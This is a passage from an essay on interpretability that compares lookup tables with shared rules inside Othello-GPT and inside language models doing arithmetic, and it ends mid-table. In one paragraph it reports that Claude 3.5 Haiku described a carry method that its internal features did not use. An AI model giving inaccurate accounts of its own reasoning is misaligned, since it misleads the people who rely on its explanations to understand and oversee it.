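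Othello-GPT's architecture could therefore explain why it has separate detectors for different squares, if it has them. But explaining why a network uses a lookup doesn't make the lookup a shared procedure.

### One description for every board size

The commentators who defend parallel systems also propose that a circuit is algorithmic if a short description can generate it, however disorderly the circuit looks. They borrow the idea from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem.

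A circuit in this sense consists of AND, OR and NOT gates connected without loops. It has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit for an eight-by-eight Othello board can't take a ten-by-ten board as input. Solving a problem at every size requires an infinite family of circuits, one for each size.

If the circuits in a family can be completely unrelated, the family can solve problems that no program can. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But suppose we number all programs and let circuit $n$ ignore its input and output 1 if program $n$ stops and 0 if it doesn't. This family gives the right answer for every program, even though each circuit only outputs a constant. Nobody could build the family, because nobody has a general way to find out which constant each circuit should output.

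Complexity theorists exclude such cases by requiring uniformity. A circuit family is uniform if a single program can print the circuit for any given size $n$. An algorithm then corresponds to a finite description of infinitely many circuits.

The capture rule easily meets this requirement, because a program with loops for the squares, directions and lengths can print the OR of ANDs for a board of any size. By this standard, a complete lookup is one member of a family that the capture rule generates, and calling it "just a lookup" leaves out its regular structure.

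The proposal is hard to apply to one trained network because uniformity is a property of families of circuits. Any single circuit belongs to some uniform family, because a program can store that circuit, print it for size eight and print something trivial for every other size. Even a table of random answers would pass. We could instead ask how short a description of the circuit can be, but that would test description length rather than uniformity.

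It also matters where the short description is. A programmer who prints the list of capture patterns has a short program that generates all of them, but training gives Othello-GPT no such program. If the network has 1,036 exact detectors, each may have become exact separately, because captures of its kind kept occurring in the training games. The detectors would then form an orderly list only because Othello is orderly. In Davies's terms, they would match a general pattern without a common component that explains the match.

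We could infer more about the network from its uniformity if training itself favoured circuits with short descriptions. The commentators raised this possibility and thought it could help explain how networks generalise, but it remains a conjecture.

### Between 1,036 components and one

The designs between a complete lookup and a single repeated step form a scale, because a network can share its work across squares, directions, lengths or any combination of these:

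| What one component covers | Components needed |
|---|---|
| One square, one direction and one length | 1,036 |
| All lengths, for one square and one direction | 336 |
| All directions, for one square and one length | 328 |
| All directions and lengths, for one square | 64 |
| All squares, for one direction and one length | 48 |
| All squares and lengths, for one direction | 8 |
| All squares and directions, for one length | 6 |
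| All squares, directions and lengths | 1 |

The 48 patterns cover eight directions and six lengths. Each is relative to a square, such as "two opposing discs to the left, then one of mine", and a convolutional network could apply all 48 at every square. If the network could also turn any ray into a standard row before checking it, it would need only six patterns, one for each length. A step that repeats for as long as it meets opposing discs would replace those six.

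People would probably call the design with 1,036 components a lookup and the design with one component a rule. The design with 48 components is harder to name. It has a table of 48 entries, but each entry expresses something general about Othello, and the table would work unchanged on a larger board for captures of up to six discs. If a researcher found these 48 components in a network, it would be reasonable to say that the network uses a lookup or that it follows a rule, but giving the number of components would be more informative than either description.

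In a program with a loop, the last row differs in kind from the others, which cover only one length at a time. A repeated step can cross a board of any width, whereas six patterns stop at six discs. But a network with a fixed number of layers can repeat a step only a fixed number of times, and each repetition needs its own copy of the step. Othello-GPT therefore can't strictly contain the single component in the last row and can only approximate it more or less closely.

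A network with fewer components may still depend on tables. A component that works for every square must receive the right squares, which requires information about which square comes next in each direction. The board has 420 such pairs of a square and its neighbour. A program usually calculates the neighbour instead of storing it. If it numbers the squares from 0 to 63, row by row, it adds 1 to go right and 8 to go down. The capture rule then depends on addition, which also has a table.

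### The table inside column addition

A child who adds 36 and 59 in columns recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and then works out 3 + 5 + 1. Recalling 6 + 9 is a lookup, because the child has memorised the sums of all 100 pairs of digits (counting 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 separately). Yet we regard column addition as a standard example of following a rule.

The memorised sums don't count against the child because each one is useful in many problems. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would have 10,000 entries, each useful for only one problem. The memorised sum 6 + 9 gives the last digit in 100 of those problems, and it also works in any other column and for numbers of any length.

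Carrying makes addition resemble Othello even more closely. A column generates a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on any carry that arrives from the right. In 4,997 + 5, the units generate a carry, the tens and hundreds pass it on, and the thousands receive it, which gives 5,002. A child finds this out one column at a time. Fast electronic adders can work out every carry at once, using a formula for the carry into column $i$:

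$$\text{carry}(i) = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big[\text{generates}(j) \wedge \text{passes}(j+1) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{passes}(i-1)\Big]$$

This is almost the same OR of ANDs as the formula for legal moves. The columns that pass on a carry correspond to the run of opposing discs, and the column that generates it corresponds to the player's own disc at the far end. The difference is that a carry can come from the next column, whereas a capture needs at least one disc in between. The commentators who defended parallel systems used a flat adder of this type as their example. Each gate performs a simple check that looks nothing like addition, but the whole circuit adds correctly.

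### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Language models also have to add within a fixed number of layers, and researchers who looked inside them have reached conclusions that seem opposed.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, from GPT-J (6 billion parameters) to Llama3-70B (70 billion), on short problems such as "226 – 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced activations in one run with activations from a run on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. A few components copied the two numbers to the end of the problem, and neurons in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's performance.

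Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Each problem falls under several heuristics, so the others could still support the right answer. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

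The models' mistakes show how such a bag of heuristics differs from a complete lookup. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so missing heuristics did not cause the errors, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A complete lookup of exact detectors does not have this weakness. Other researchers had found many heuristics in Othello-GPT. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but find it more surprising that models rely on them for arithmetic, where no heuristic is likely to cover every result.

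Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something that looks much more like a single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly, respectively. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent a number $a$ by its place on a line and on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine values describe this shape, which they call a generalised helix: $a$ itself, and

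$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with ten places, 36 is at 6, and adding 59 moves the hand forward nine places to 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles and the line help identify the rest of the number.

They tested the idea by replacing GPT-J's activations for the first number with an approximation built from the nine values. Real activations from the correct problem raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34, and the approximation raised it by 7.21. They then traced the stages of the computation. Layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

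They suspect that the middle layers combine the two helices using an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they could not isolate this calculation. The evidence for one algorithm is thus weakest at the addition step, which a set of separate neurons might be performing instead.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Newer research suggests that the two accounts partly describe the same neurons at different levels. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a cycle of twelve. When they moved the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14.

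Researchers traced the model's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. The model uses largely the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86 per cent.

Individually, the neurons resemble heuristics. One is active when an even and an odd number add to an odd result. Another, in questions about the time, combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of five with a signal that the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, which is very close to an entry in an addition table for remainders after dividing by five. But the neurons also form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds up to a direction that points to the right place on its circle. Feucht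 and colleagues saw some answers of 114 where they expected 14, which occupies the same place on every circle because all six periods divide 100.

At least here, "a bag of heuristics" and "a clock" are compatible descriptions. The clock describes what a group of neurons achieves together, and the heuristics describe when each neuron is active. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of much smaller networks trained on addition with remainders. It describes their method as a majority vote among periodic signals and treats the vote as a single algorithm.

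The 28 neurons are also a partial answer to the objection about fixed depth. Llama-3.1-8B has no loops either, but it uses the same set of neurons for problems about quite different things. Sharing neurons is easier in addition than in Othello because the model first brings both numbers to the same place in the text, where the same neurons can read them. Othello-GPT would have to do something comparable with the contents of 64 squares.

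Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses one lookup-table entry in different contexts. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer on one path and works out the last digit on another, where an internal feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements and in references to academic journals. In one reference, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, which it can do by adding 36 to the year before the journal's first volume. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

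When asked how it had found 36 + 59, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its internal features showed no sign of that method. In Quine's terms, Claude could state the rule taught in school, but the rule didn't guide its answer.

A model can use the same neurons for different kinds of text without using the same neurons for different numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of heuristic neurons served all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the neurons pass the arithmetic equivalent of Davies's test for captures,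 because they serve many ways of posing one calculation. But a model could also reuse a complete table of sums in every format, just as Othello-GPT could use a complete lookup in every game.

Researchers also still debate how language models add in general, according to *The Shape of Addition* (2026). The paper questions an assumption behind many of the rival accounts, that a carry is either present or absent inside the network. It proposes that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it imperfectly. If so, even describing addition as a list of yes-or-no checks would be an idealisation.

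Carries also raise doubts about the addition circuits that researchers have found. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that carries remain difficult even for leading models, and asks whether models rely on the known circuits or whether those circuits are only incidental to the computation. Probes can detect carry information in a model's activations, but the work the paper reviews doesn't show that the model uses that information to produce its answer.

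## What has been found inside Othello-GPT?

In 2024, four researchers concluded that Othello-GPT, like language models doing arithmetic, probably works by a bag of heuristics. They called this their best guess and said they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics. Their conclusion covers two tasks, tracking the board and deriving the legal moves from it, and the evidence for the two is quite different. For legal moves, they found hundreds of neurons that are nearly exact pattern detectors. For tracking the board, the neuron they traced most closely relies on a cue that regularly fails.

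### Neurons that match capture patterns

A blog post, *othello gpt 1* (2025), gives a simple example of a pattern detector from an Othello-playing transformer. Neuron 415 in layer 5 (L5N415) is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and it then raises the network's output for F2. This is a single capture pattern with one trapped disc.

To search for such neurons in bulk, the 2024 team counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a threshold. They then compared the boards on which it was on with the boards that contained certain capture patterns, and measured the agreement with the F1 score. Suppose a neuron is correctly on for $TP$ boards, on without the pattern for $FP$ boards, and off despite the pattern for $FN$ boards. Then

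$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron that never detects the pattern scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because any given pattern is absent from most boards, so a neuron that was always off would be right about nearly all of them. A neuron that is correctly on for 1,000 boards can make at most 20 mistakes, counting false alarms and misses together, to score above 0.99, and at most 222 to score above 0.9.

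Over 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. These neurons generally match a union of patterns, meaning they are on when any pattern from a small group is present. All the patterns in a group make the same move legal.

Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 capture patterns, or about 779. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and relaxed the restriction to single-move neurons, coverage rose to 90.6 per cent, or about 939 patterns. Both percentages may understate how close the network comes to a complete lookup, because the total may include 76 patterns for the centre squares that never occur in a game. If so, the looser search found detectors for 939 of the 960 patterns that can occur.

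But the looser figure of 90.6 per cent is harder to interpret, because it relaxes the single-move restriction. Some neurons in Othello-GPT are active at every move of every game, so they count as perfect detectors for the union of all patterns but provide no information about any of them. The team introduced the restriction to exclude such neurons.

A neuron can also score highly on a union of patterns while missing one of them. For example, a neuron might be expected to respond to two patterns, one present on 1,000 test boards and the other on ten. If it misses the second pattern every time and makes no other mistake, its F1 score for the union is still 0.995. A high score is most likely to hide the absence of rare patterns, which probably include many of the longest.

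The single-move restriction also limited what the search could find. A shared procedure might include a neuron that does the same step for many squares, and the team's filter would have discarded it. The search found many neurons in Othello-GPT of the kind a lookup needs, but it was not designed to find the kind a shared procedure needs.

### Switching the detectors off

A neuron can match a pattern perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. Researchers test for an effect by ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activation at zero or at its average value and running the network again.

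The 2024 team ablated each of their pattern neurons on games that contained its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the patterns make legal fell by an average of 1.5 per cent, while the probability of other squares rose by 0.03 per cent. The effect is on the right square but small. In a strict complete lookup with one detector per pattern, removing a detector would make a move look illegal whenever that pattern was the move's only capture.

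The test may underestimate the detectors' effect. Because the team ablated one neuron at a time, a second neuron for the same pattern could have kept the move's probability up. Moves that capture along several lines, like White's at E3, also stay legal without the ablated pattern.

Ablation had the opposite effect in layer 7, the last layer. Removing a pattern neuron there raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team suspects that this comes from the training task, in which the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If the detectors in earlier layers add up, a move that captures in three directions will receive more support than a move that captures in one. The suppression in layer 7 might turn this sum into something closer to an OR, which doesn't depend on how many of its conditions hold. This explanation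 is plausible but is still a guess.

### From neurons to formulas

Singh and colleagues, who include two members of the 2024 team, started instead from each neuron and looked for a formula that describes when it is active.

They did this by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and here each route through it ends in a predicted activation for the neuron. The questions could be about the state of any square, the most recent move, or which discs had just changed colour. A route that ends in a high activation is an AND of the answers along it, and all such routes together make an OR of ANDs.

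The researchers scored each tree by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons scored above 0.7. Formulas that add up separate contributions from a few squares did worse than trees, as we would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of squares.

An $R^2$ of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, since it can leave almost a third of the variation unexplained. On the other hand, each tree could test at most four conditions on any path. That is enough for captures of one or two discs, but it can only approximate detectors for the other 440 patterns, which involve at least five squares. Because of this limit, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, some of the remaining 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may also be pattern detectors.

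They then replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network's predictions hardly changed, whereas removing the same neurons or fixing them at their averages sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The formulas therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute. But the other neurons kept their original activations, including more than half of layer 5 and all of layer 7, so the experiment doesn't show that the formulas could pick out the legal moves on their own.

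### Removing one way to make a move legal

To test individual captures, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Each pattern traps a single disc and makes the square legal. The researchers randomly made one pattern the target and the other the control. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the target, then set all of those neurons to zero. They compared positions from 500 games that contained only the target with positions that contained only the control.

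If the neurons really detect the target pattern, ablating them should hurt the move when the target makes it legal and leave it alone when the control does. The results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block were:

| Effect on the move's probability | Target present | Control present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of positions where it falls below 10% of its original value | 0.344 | 0.079 |
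| Share where it falls below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share where it falls below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The most severe drops are about ten times as common in the target positions, which is good evidence that the neurons do what their formulas describe. Over all 60 squares, the corresponding shares are 0.058 and 0.015, a ratio of about four. Singh and colleagues think the result is weaker near the centre because the network uses more shared computation for those squares, which would mean that part of the network departs from a complete lookup.

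The control positions also show that directions share some neurons. When a different line makes the same move legal, removing the neurons selected for one capture still lowers the move's probability, by half as much as in the target positions. Some of these neurons may match unions that span two directions, and others may support the move more generally.

Even in the target positions, though, the move keeps at least a hundredth of its original probability in 92 per cent of cases, and at least a tenth in about two thirds. After the ablation, the network still ranks every legal move above every illegal one in 99.8 per cent of the positions. Removing every detector for a move's only capture from a complete lookup would have dropped the move to the level of the illegal ones.

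The choice of positions may be part of the explanation. The researchers excluded positions that contained both patterns, but they don't mention excluding those where the move also captured along a third line. The trees may also have missed some detectors for the target pattern, especially if several neurons act together as one detector. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are "other prediction mechanisms that we are missing". These could be more detectors or something closer to a shared procedure, and we can't tell which from the ablations.

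### A smaller network with fewer exact detectors

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) found far fewer exact detectors in the late layers of a different network, which has six layers and plays on a six-by-six board. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Zhang trained a replacement for the neurons in each layer. Each replacement has 8,192 artificial features, only a few of which are usually active at once. The replacements kept the network's accuracy within a third of a percentage point of the original 99.62 per cent.

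Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature was active. In the first layer, the trees predicted 58.1 per cent of the analysed features with an F1 score above 0.99. That share fell with every layer, to 4.1 per cent in the fifth and 1.8 per cent in the sixth. Zhang also pruned the sixth layer to the 800 features needed to keep accuracy above 99.5 per cent. Only two of these had F1 scores above 0.99, although 494 had scores above 0.9.

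Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of Othello-GPT. Their looser standard could explain some of the difference, and so could the role of the last layer. They left that layer out of their replacement experiment because it seems to tidy up the final output. The last layer's role wouldn't explain the low share in Zhang's fifth layer, though. Zhang attributes much of the shortfall to the list of board features that the trees could use, so some of the unexplained features may exactly detect something that wasn't on the list.

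Zhang's result is about another network, so it doesn't refute the findings in Othello-GPT. But it shows that a network can identify legal moves almost perfectly even though researchers can describe very few of its late features exactly. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a complete set of readable detectors.

### Exact detectors and fallible cues

The phrase "bag of heuristics" obscures a difference between these neurons. A neuron that is on exactly when a capture pattern is on the board isn't implementing a heuristic, because the pattern guarantees that the move is legal, whereas a heuristic can give the wrong result even when a neuron implements it perfectly.

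The neuron L1N421, which helps the network track the board, follows a heuristic. As the case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* explains, it becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in from the edge, B4 and C4, are both occupied. It then pushes the board representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". (The network is now predicting the other player's move, so any discs that the last player captured count as theirs.)

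The cue makes sense because a move at the edge often captures inwards. But a move to A4 can also capture along the edge or a diagonal, and B4 or C4 may then still belong to the other player.

The case study covered 50 games. In 37, B4 and C4 were both "theirs" after the move to A4, as the cue predicts. In six, one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 stayed off. In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine", but the neuron was active anyway and pushed the board representation in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected all of these mistakes by layer 4.

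The case study also explains how the network avoids a mistake when B4 is empty. If A4 is played before B4, another neuron, L0N377, is active and suppresses L1N421. If B4 is played first, three attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves) keep L0N377 inactive.

Even when the cue is right, it accounts for only part of the result. At move 5 of one game, it contributed 20 to 25 per cent of the change that made C4 read as "theirs". Two other neurons in the same layer also contributed, and they too affect several squares on that line. The network seems to classify a square by adding up many overlapping cues, some of which are wrong.

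L1N421 is as local as a pattern detector, since its rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. But while adding the missing detectors to an incomplete lookup eventually gives the capture rule, adding more fallible cues like L1N421 doesn't guarantee that result, because it depends on whether the right cues outweigh the wrong ones on each board.

The network also uses fallible cues to predict legal moves. The 2024 team found neurons that respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, whatever moves the players have made. These help because edge and corner moves are rarely legal early on. The team also suspects that the network favours empty squares next to occupied ones. Every legal move is on such a square, but so are many illegal ones.

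In some positions, a cue like this makes the network's predictions worse. Zhang switched off one early feature of the smaller network at the third move of a game, and the total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1 to 91.4 per cent. So even if Othello-GPT had a complete set of exact detectors, their output would be mixed with the output of neurons that can be wrong.

### Testing a lookup for flips

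*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tests whether the network also uses a lookup to flip discs. Attention heads first copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves that flipped it. Maar's simplified version of this process matched the attention layers' effect on 81.8 per cent of occupied squares. The network must then flip the discs captured by the latest move.

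Some neurons seemed to do this one pattern at a time. For example, L1N1411 appeared to be active when a disc placed on H7, G6 or F5 captured a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar generalised from such cases to a set of rules, each specifying the disc at the far end, a direction and the number of discs to flip. A capture pattern contains the same information, read from the other end. In effect, Maar hypothesised that the network has a lookup for flips.

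For each move, Maar worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons assigned to those rules, and ablated all the others by fixing them at their average activations. If the hypothesis were right, the remaining neurons should have been enough to flip the right discs. The results were no better than when Maar ablated every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that Maar ablated far fewer.

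Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. The experiment covered only one family of rules and used a lenient test to decide which neurons followed them. Maar also thoroughly checked only one example and says there may be a bug in the code.

The failure is still a useful warning that a few convincing neurons can suggest a general mechanism the network doesn't have. Maar had seen many neurons with the right weights and had traced two flips to single neurons, so Maar expected the larger experiment to succeed. That early evidence was much like the evidence for pattern detectors. The legality detectors have held up better so far, since Singh and colleagues tested them on 60 squares and found the predicted difference from the controls.

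### What the error rates measure

Unlike a complete lookup with the right board, Othello-GPT makes mistakes, but how many depends on what we count.

The most cited figure, the 0.01 per cent from Li and colleagues, measures only how often the model's top prediction is an illegal move. The same error rate was 5.17 per cent for a version trained on about 110,000 championship games. That version had far fewer training games and saw only strategic play, so we can't tell which difference raised its error rate.

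The top prediction is a poor test of completeness. A missing detector makes a legal move look illegal, which rarely causes the top prediction to be an illegal move. If ten moves are legal, a network could lack the detectors for nine of them and still rank a legal move first.

Another of Maar's experiments shows that the error rate for the top prediction can stay low even when the network's predictions get worse overall. Maar removed most of what layer 6 passes directly to the neurons of the last layer, so they had to rely mainly on what attention brings in. The top-prediction error rate rose only from 0.007 to 0.061 per cent, while an F1 score for the network's predictions fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

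Cao and colleagues report that the total probability of illegal moves reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. According to their appendix, this figure is the cumulative risk by that point in the game, or about 0.13 per cent per move, although the main text presents it as the chance of an illegal prediction at move 58 itself. They also let the network play 1,000 games against itself by drawing moves at random from its own predictions. Every move was legal in 885 games, and the other 115 contained at least one illegal move.

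These figures include unlikely predictions as well as the top one, but they count only illegal moves the network might play, not legal moves it overlooks. Singh and colleagues used a measure that detects both kinds of error. If a position has $K$ legal moves, the network passes only if those moves are its top $K$ predictions. Before any ablation, it failed in about one in 20,000 positions. All the tested positions contained one of the chosen one-disc captures, so they may be easier than average.

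Some errors may occur even when no detector is missing, because an exact detector will give the wrong answer if the board representation has the wrong colour for a disc. Singh and colleagues found no backup for this representation. When they erased the directions in the activations that their probe used for a square and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to 33 per cent, no better than chance. The 2024 team suggested examining the network's mistakes to see whether they occur in rare cases that its heuristics handle badly. Error rates alone can't distinguish those mistakes from ones caused by an incorrect board representation.

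### Detectors found and completeness proved

Othello-GPT is more accurate than its known detectors can explain. At the strict bar, single-move neurons cover only about three quarters of the capture patterns, yet the network rarely misjudges a move, so it must handle most of the remaining patterns some other way. It may use detectors spread over several neurons, neurons that serve many squares at once, or a shared step that nobody has found.

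We can't be sure about the covered patterns either. A sample of 60,000 boards from ordinary games contains only a tiny fraction of the $3^{61}$ boards that fit a one-disc pattern. It can show that a neuron is reliable in such games, but not that the neuron stays on for every arrangement of the other squares. Proving that would take an argument from the network's weights, and all of these studies rely on samples.

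The complete lookup is an idealisation of Othello-GPT. The network is close enough to a complete lookup to make comparing such a lookup with the capture rule worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't show that the network's detectors cover every case or that they work without shared steps.

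## Can causal abstraction tell the lookup from the rule?

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use causal abstraction to decide what counts as a component and which step it carries out. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if it describes the network correctly both when the network runs normally and when someone changes values inside it. A complete lookup and a scan that agree on every board may still react differently to such changes, so the method looks well suited to telling them apart.

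### When a simple model fits a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the simple model as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The network's variables are its activations, while the variables in a simple model of Othello might be "this square is theirs" or "this move is legal".

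An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets everything that depends on them adjust. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the simple model and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the network under intervention $i$. $\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the full set of values that the network's variables then take. We also need two translations: $\tau$ turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The simple model fits if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

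$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the simple model. Both procedures must end in the same state.

Geiger and colleagues build the translations from an alignment. The alignment assigns each variable in the simple model its own group of network variables and a function that computes the simple variable's value from the group's values. Groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. Any alignment is equivalent to dropping some network variables, merging others, and merging some of their values.

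Nobody can try every intervention on a real network, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copy one group of activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. Then they make the matching replacement in the simple model and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

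### Three models of one ray

If an empty square's ray has only three squares, b, c and d, a move there can capture one disc (b theirs, c mine, d anything) or two (b and c theirs, d mine). The three squares have 27 possible settings, and four of them make the move legal.

Two small networks could both start from a correct encoding of the board. The lookup network has one detector for each pattern and classifies the move as legal if either detector is on. The scanning network first computes whether b is theirs, then whether b and c are both theirs. It combines the first result with "c is mine" and the second with "d is mine", which gives two capture signals, and classifies the move as legal if either signal is on.

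Here are three simple models that we might try to fit to them:

| Model | Inner variables | The move is legal if |
|---|---|---|
| A | P1: b theirs, c mine. P2: b and c theirs, d mine | P1 or P2 holds |
| B | K: a capture exists in this direction | K holds |
| C | R1: b theirs. R2: R1 holds and c is theirs | R1 holds and c is mine, or R2 holds and d is mine |

Model A fits the lookup network if P1 and P2 stand for the two detectors. If we copy an active two-disc detector into a run on an empty ray, the move becomes legal in both the network and the model. Model A also fits the scanning network if P1 and P2 stand for the capture signals. The scanning network's intermediate results belong to no group because A has no variable for them.

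Model B is model A with P1 and P2 merged into a single variable that is true when at least one of them holds, so B also fits both networks. A test of B has to set both detectors together, since B has no variable for either one alone.

B rules out more on a whole board, where each square needs eight such variables, one per direction. A network might combine all directions first for captures of one disc, then for captures of two, and so on. It would classify every move correctly, but nothing in it would correspond to "a capture exists to the left", so B would fail.

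Model C fits the scanning network, with R1 and R2 standing for its two intermediate results. But no function of the lookup network's two detector outputs can recover R1. Both detectors are off when b is theirs and c and d are empty, and also when all three squares are empty, yet R1 is true on the first board and false on the second. A similar pair of boards shows that the outputs can't recover R2 either.

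That leaves the encoding of the board. R1 is not a problem there because the encoding includes the fact "b is theirs", but the encoding is only the shared input that any complete lookup has.

The variable R2 separates the networks. Suppose it stands for the encoding of b and c together. On the base board, b is theirs, c is mine and d is empty, so the move is legal because it traps one disc. We then copy in the encoding of b and c from a board where both are theirs. In model C, setting R2 to true leaves the move legal, since R1 still holds and c is still mine. In the lookup network, the copy overwrites c, so the encoding now contains two opposing discs followed by an empty square. Neither detector is on, and the move is illegal.

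A more careful alignment might avoid overwriting "c is mine". If the encoding has separate signals for "theirs" and "mine", R2 could stand for just the two "theirs" signals of b and c. The example above then gives the right result. But copying those signals from a board where b is empty sets R2 to false. In model C the move stays legal, because trapping one disc doesn't depend on R2. In the network, b no longer registers as theirs, so the one-disc detector switches off and the move becomes illegal.

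No other selection of the lookup network's variables works either. Setting R2 to true must be able to produce a two-disc capture on a board where b is empty, so R2's group has to include the signal that b is theirs. Changing R2 then also disturbs one-disc captures. Adding detectors to the group doesn't help, because both detectors are off on some boards where R2 is true.

On this short ray, only the two-disc capture uses R2. On a longer ray, every capture of two or more discs would use it, and R2 would be the kind of component that Davies's causal systematicity requires.

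### Choosing the level of detail

Whether the lookup network implements the capture rule therefore depends on which variables we include in the rule. If implementing it means classifying a move as legal because a capture exists, model B is enough and both networks qualify. If it also means tracking how far a run has got, we need model C and only the scanning network qualifies. The capture rule as players learn it doesn't determine which model to use, because it specifies only which lines capture, not how to check them.

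A less detailed explanation can be better. Geiger and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because scarlet would have had the same effect. Similarly, a move that is legal because it traps two discs would still be legal if it trapped one, so "a capture exists" explains its legality better than the exact pattern does. But if damage to one part of a network stopped it from recognizing captures of two or more discs and left the rest intact, model C could explain why and model B couldn't.

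The test is also better at showing that a network has a shared step than at showing that it doesn't. If model C fits, the network has an intermediate result that several captures can use. If model A fits, we can't conclude that the network is a lookup, because A also fits the scanning network. To show that a network is a complete lookup, researchers would have to rule out C and every other model with a shared step, under every reasonable alignment. For example, Singh and colleagues' success in replacing neurons with formulas supports something like model A, so it doesn't exclude shared steps earlier in the network.

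### How a wrong model can score well

Researchers rarely find a model that fits perfectly, and usually report the interchange intervention accuracy. The three-square ray is small enough to work out this score exactly, since 27 bases and 27 sources give 729 pairs. In model C, replacing R2 changes whether the move is legal in 45 of them and makes no difference in the other 684. The table gives the number of pairs in which network and model agree:

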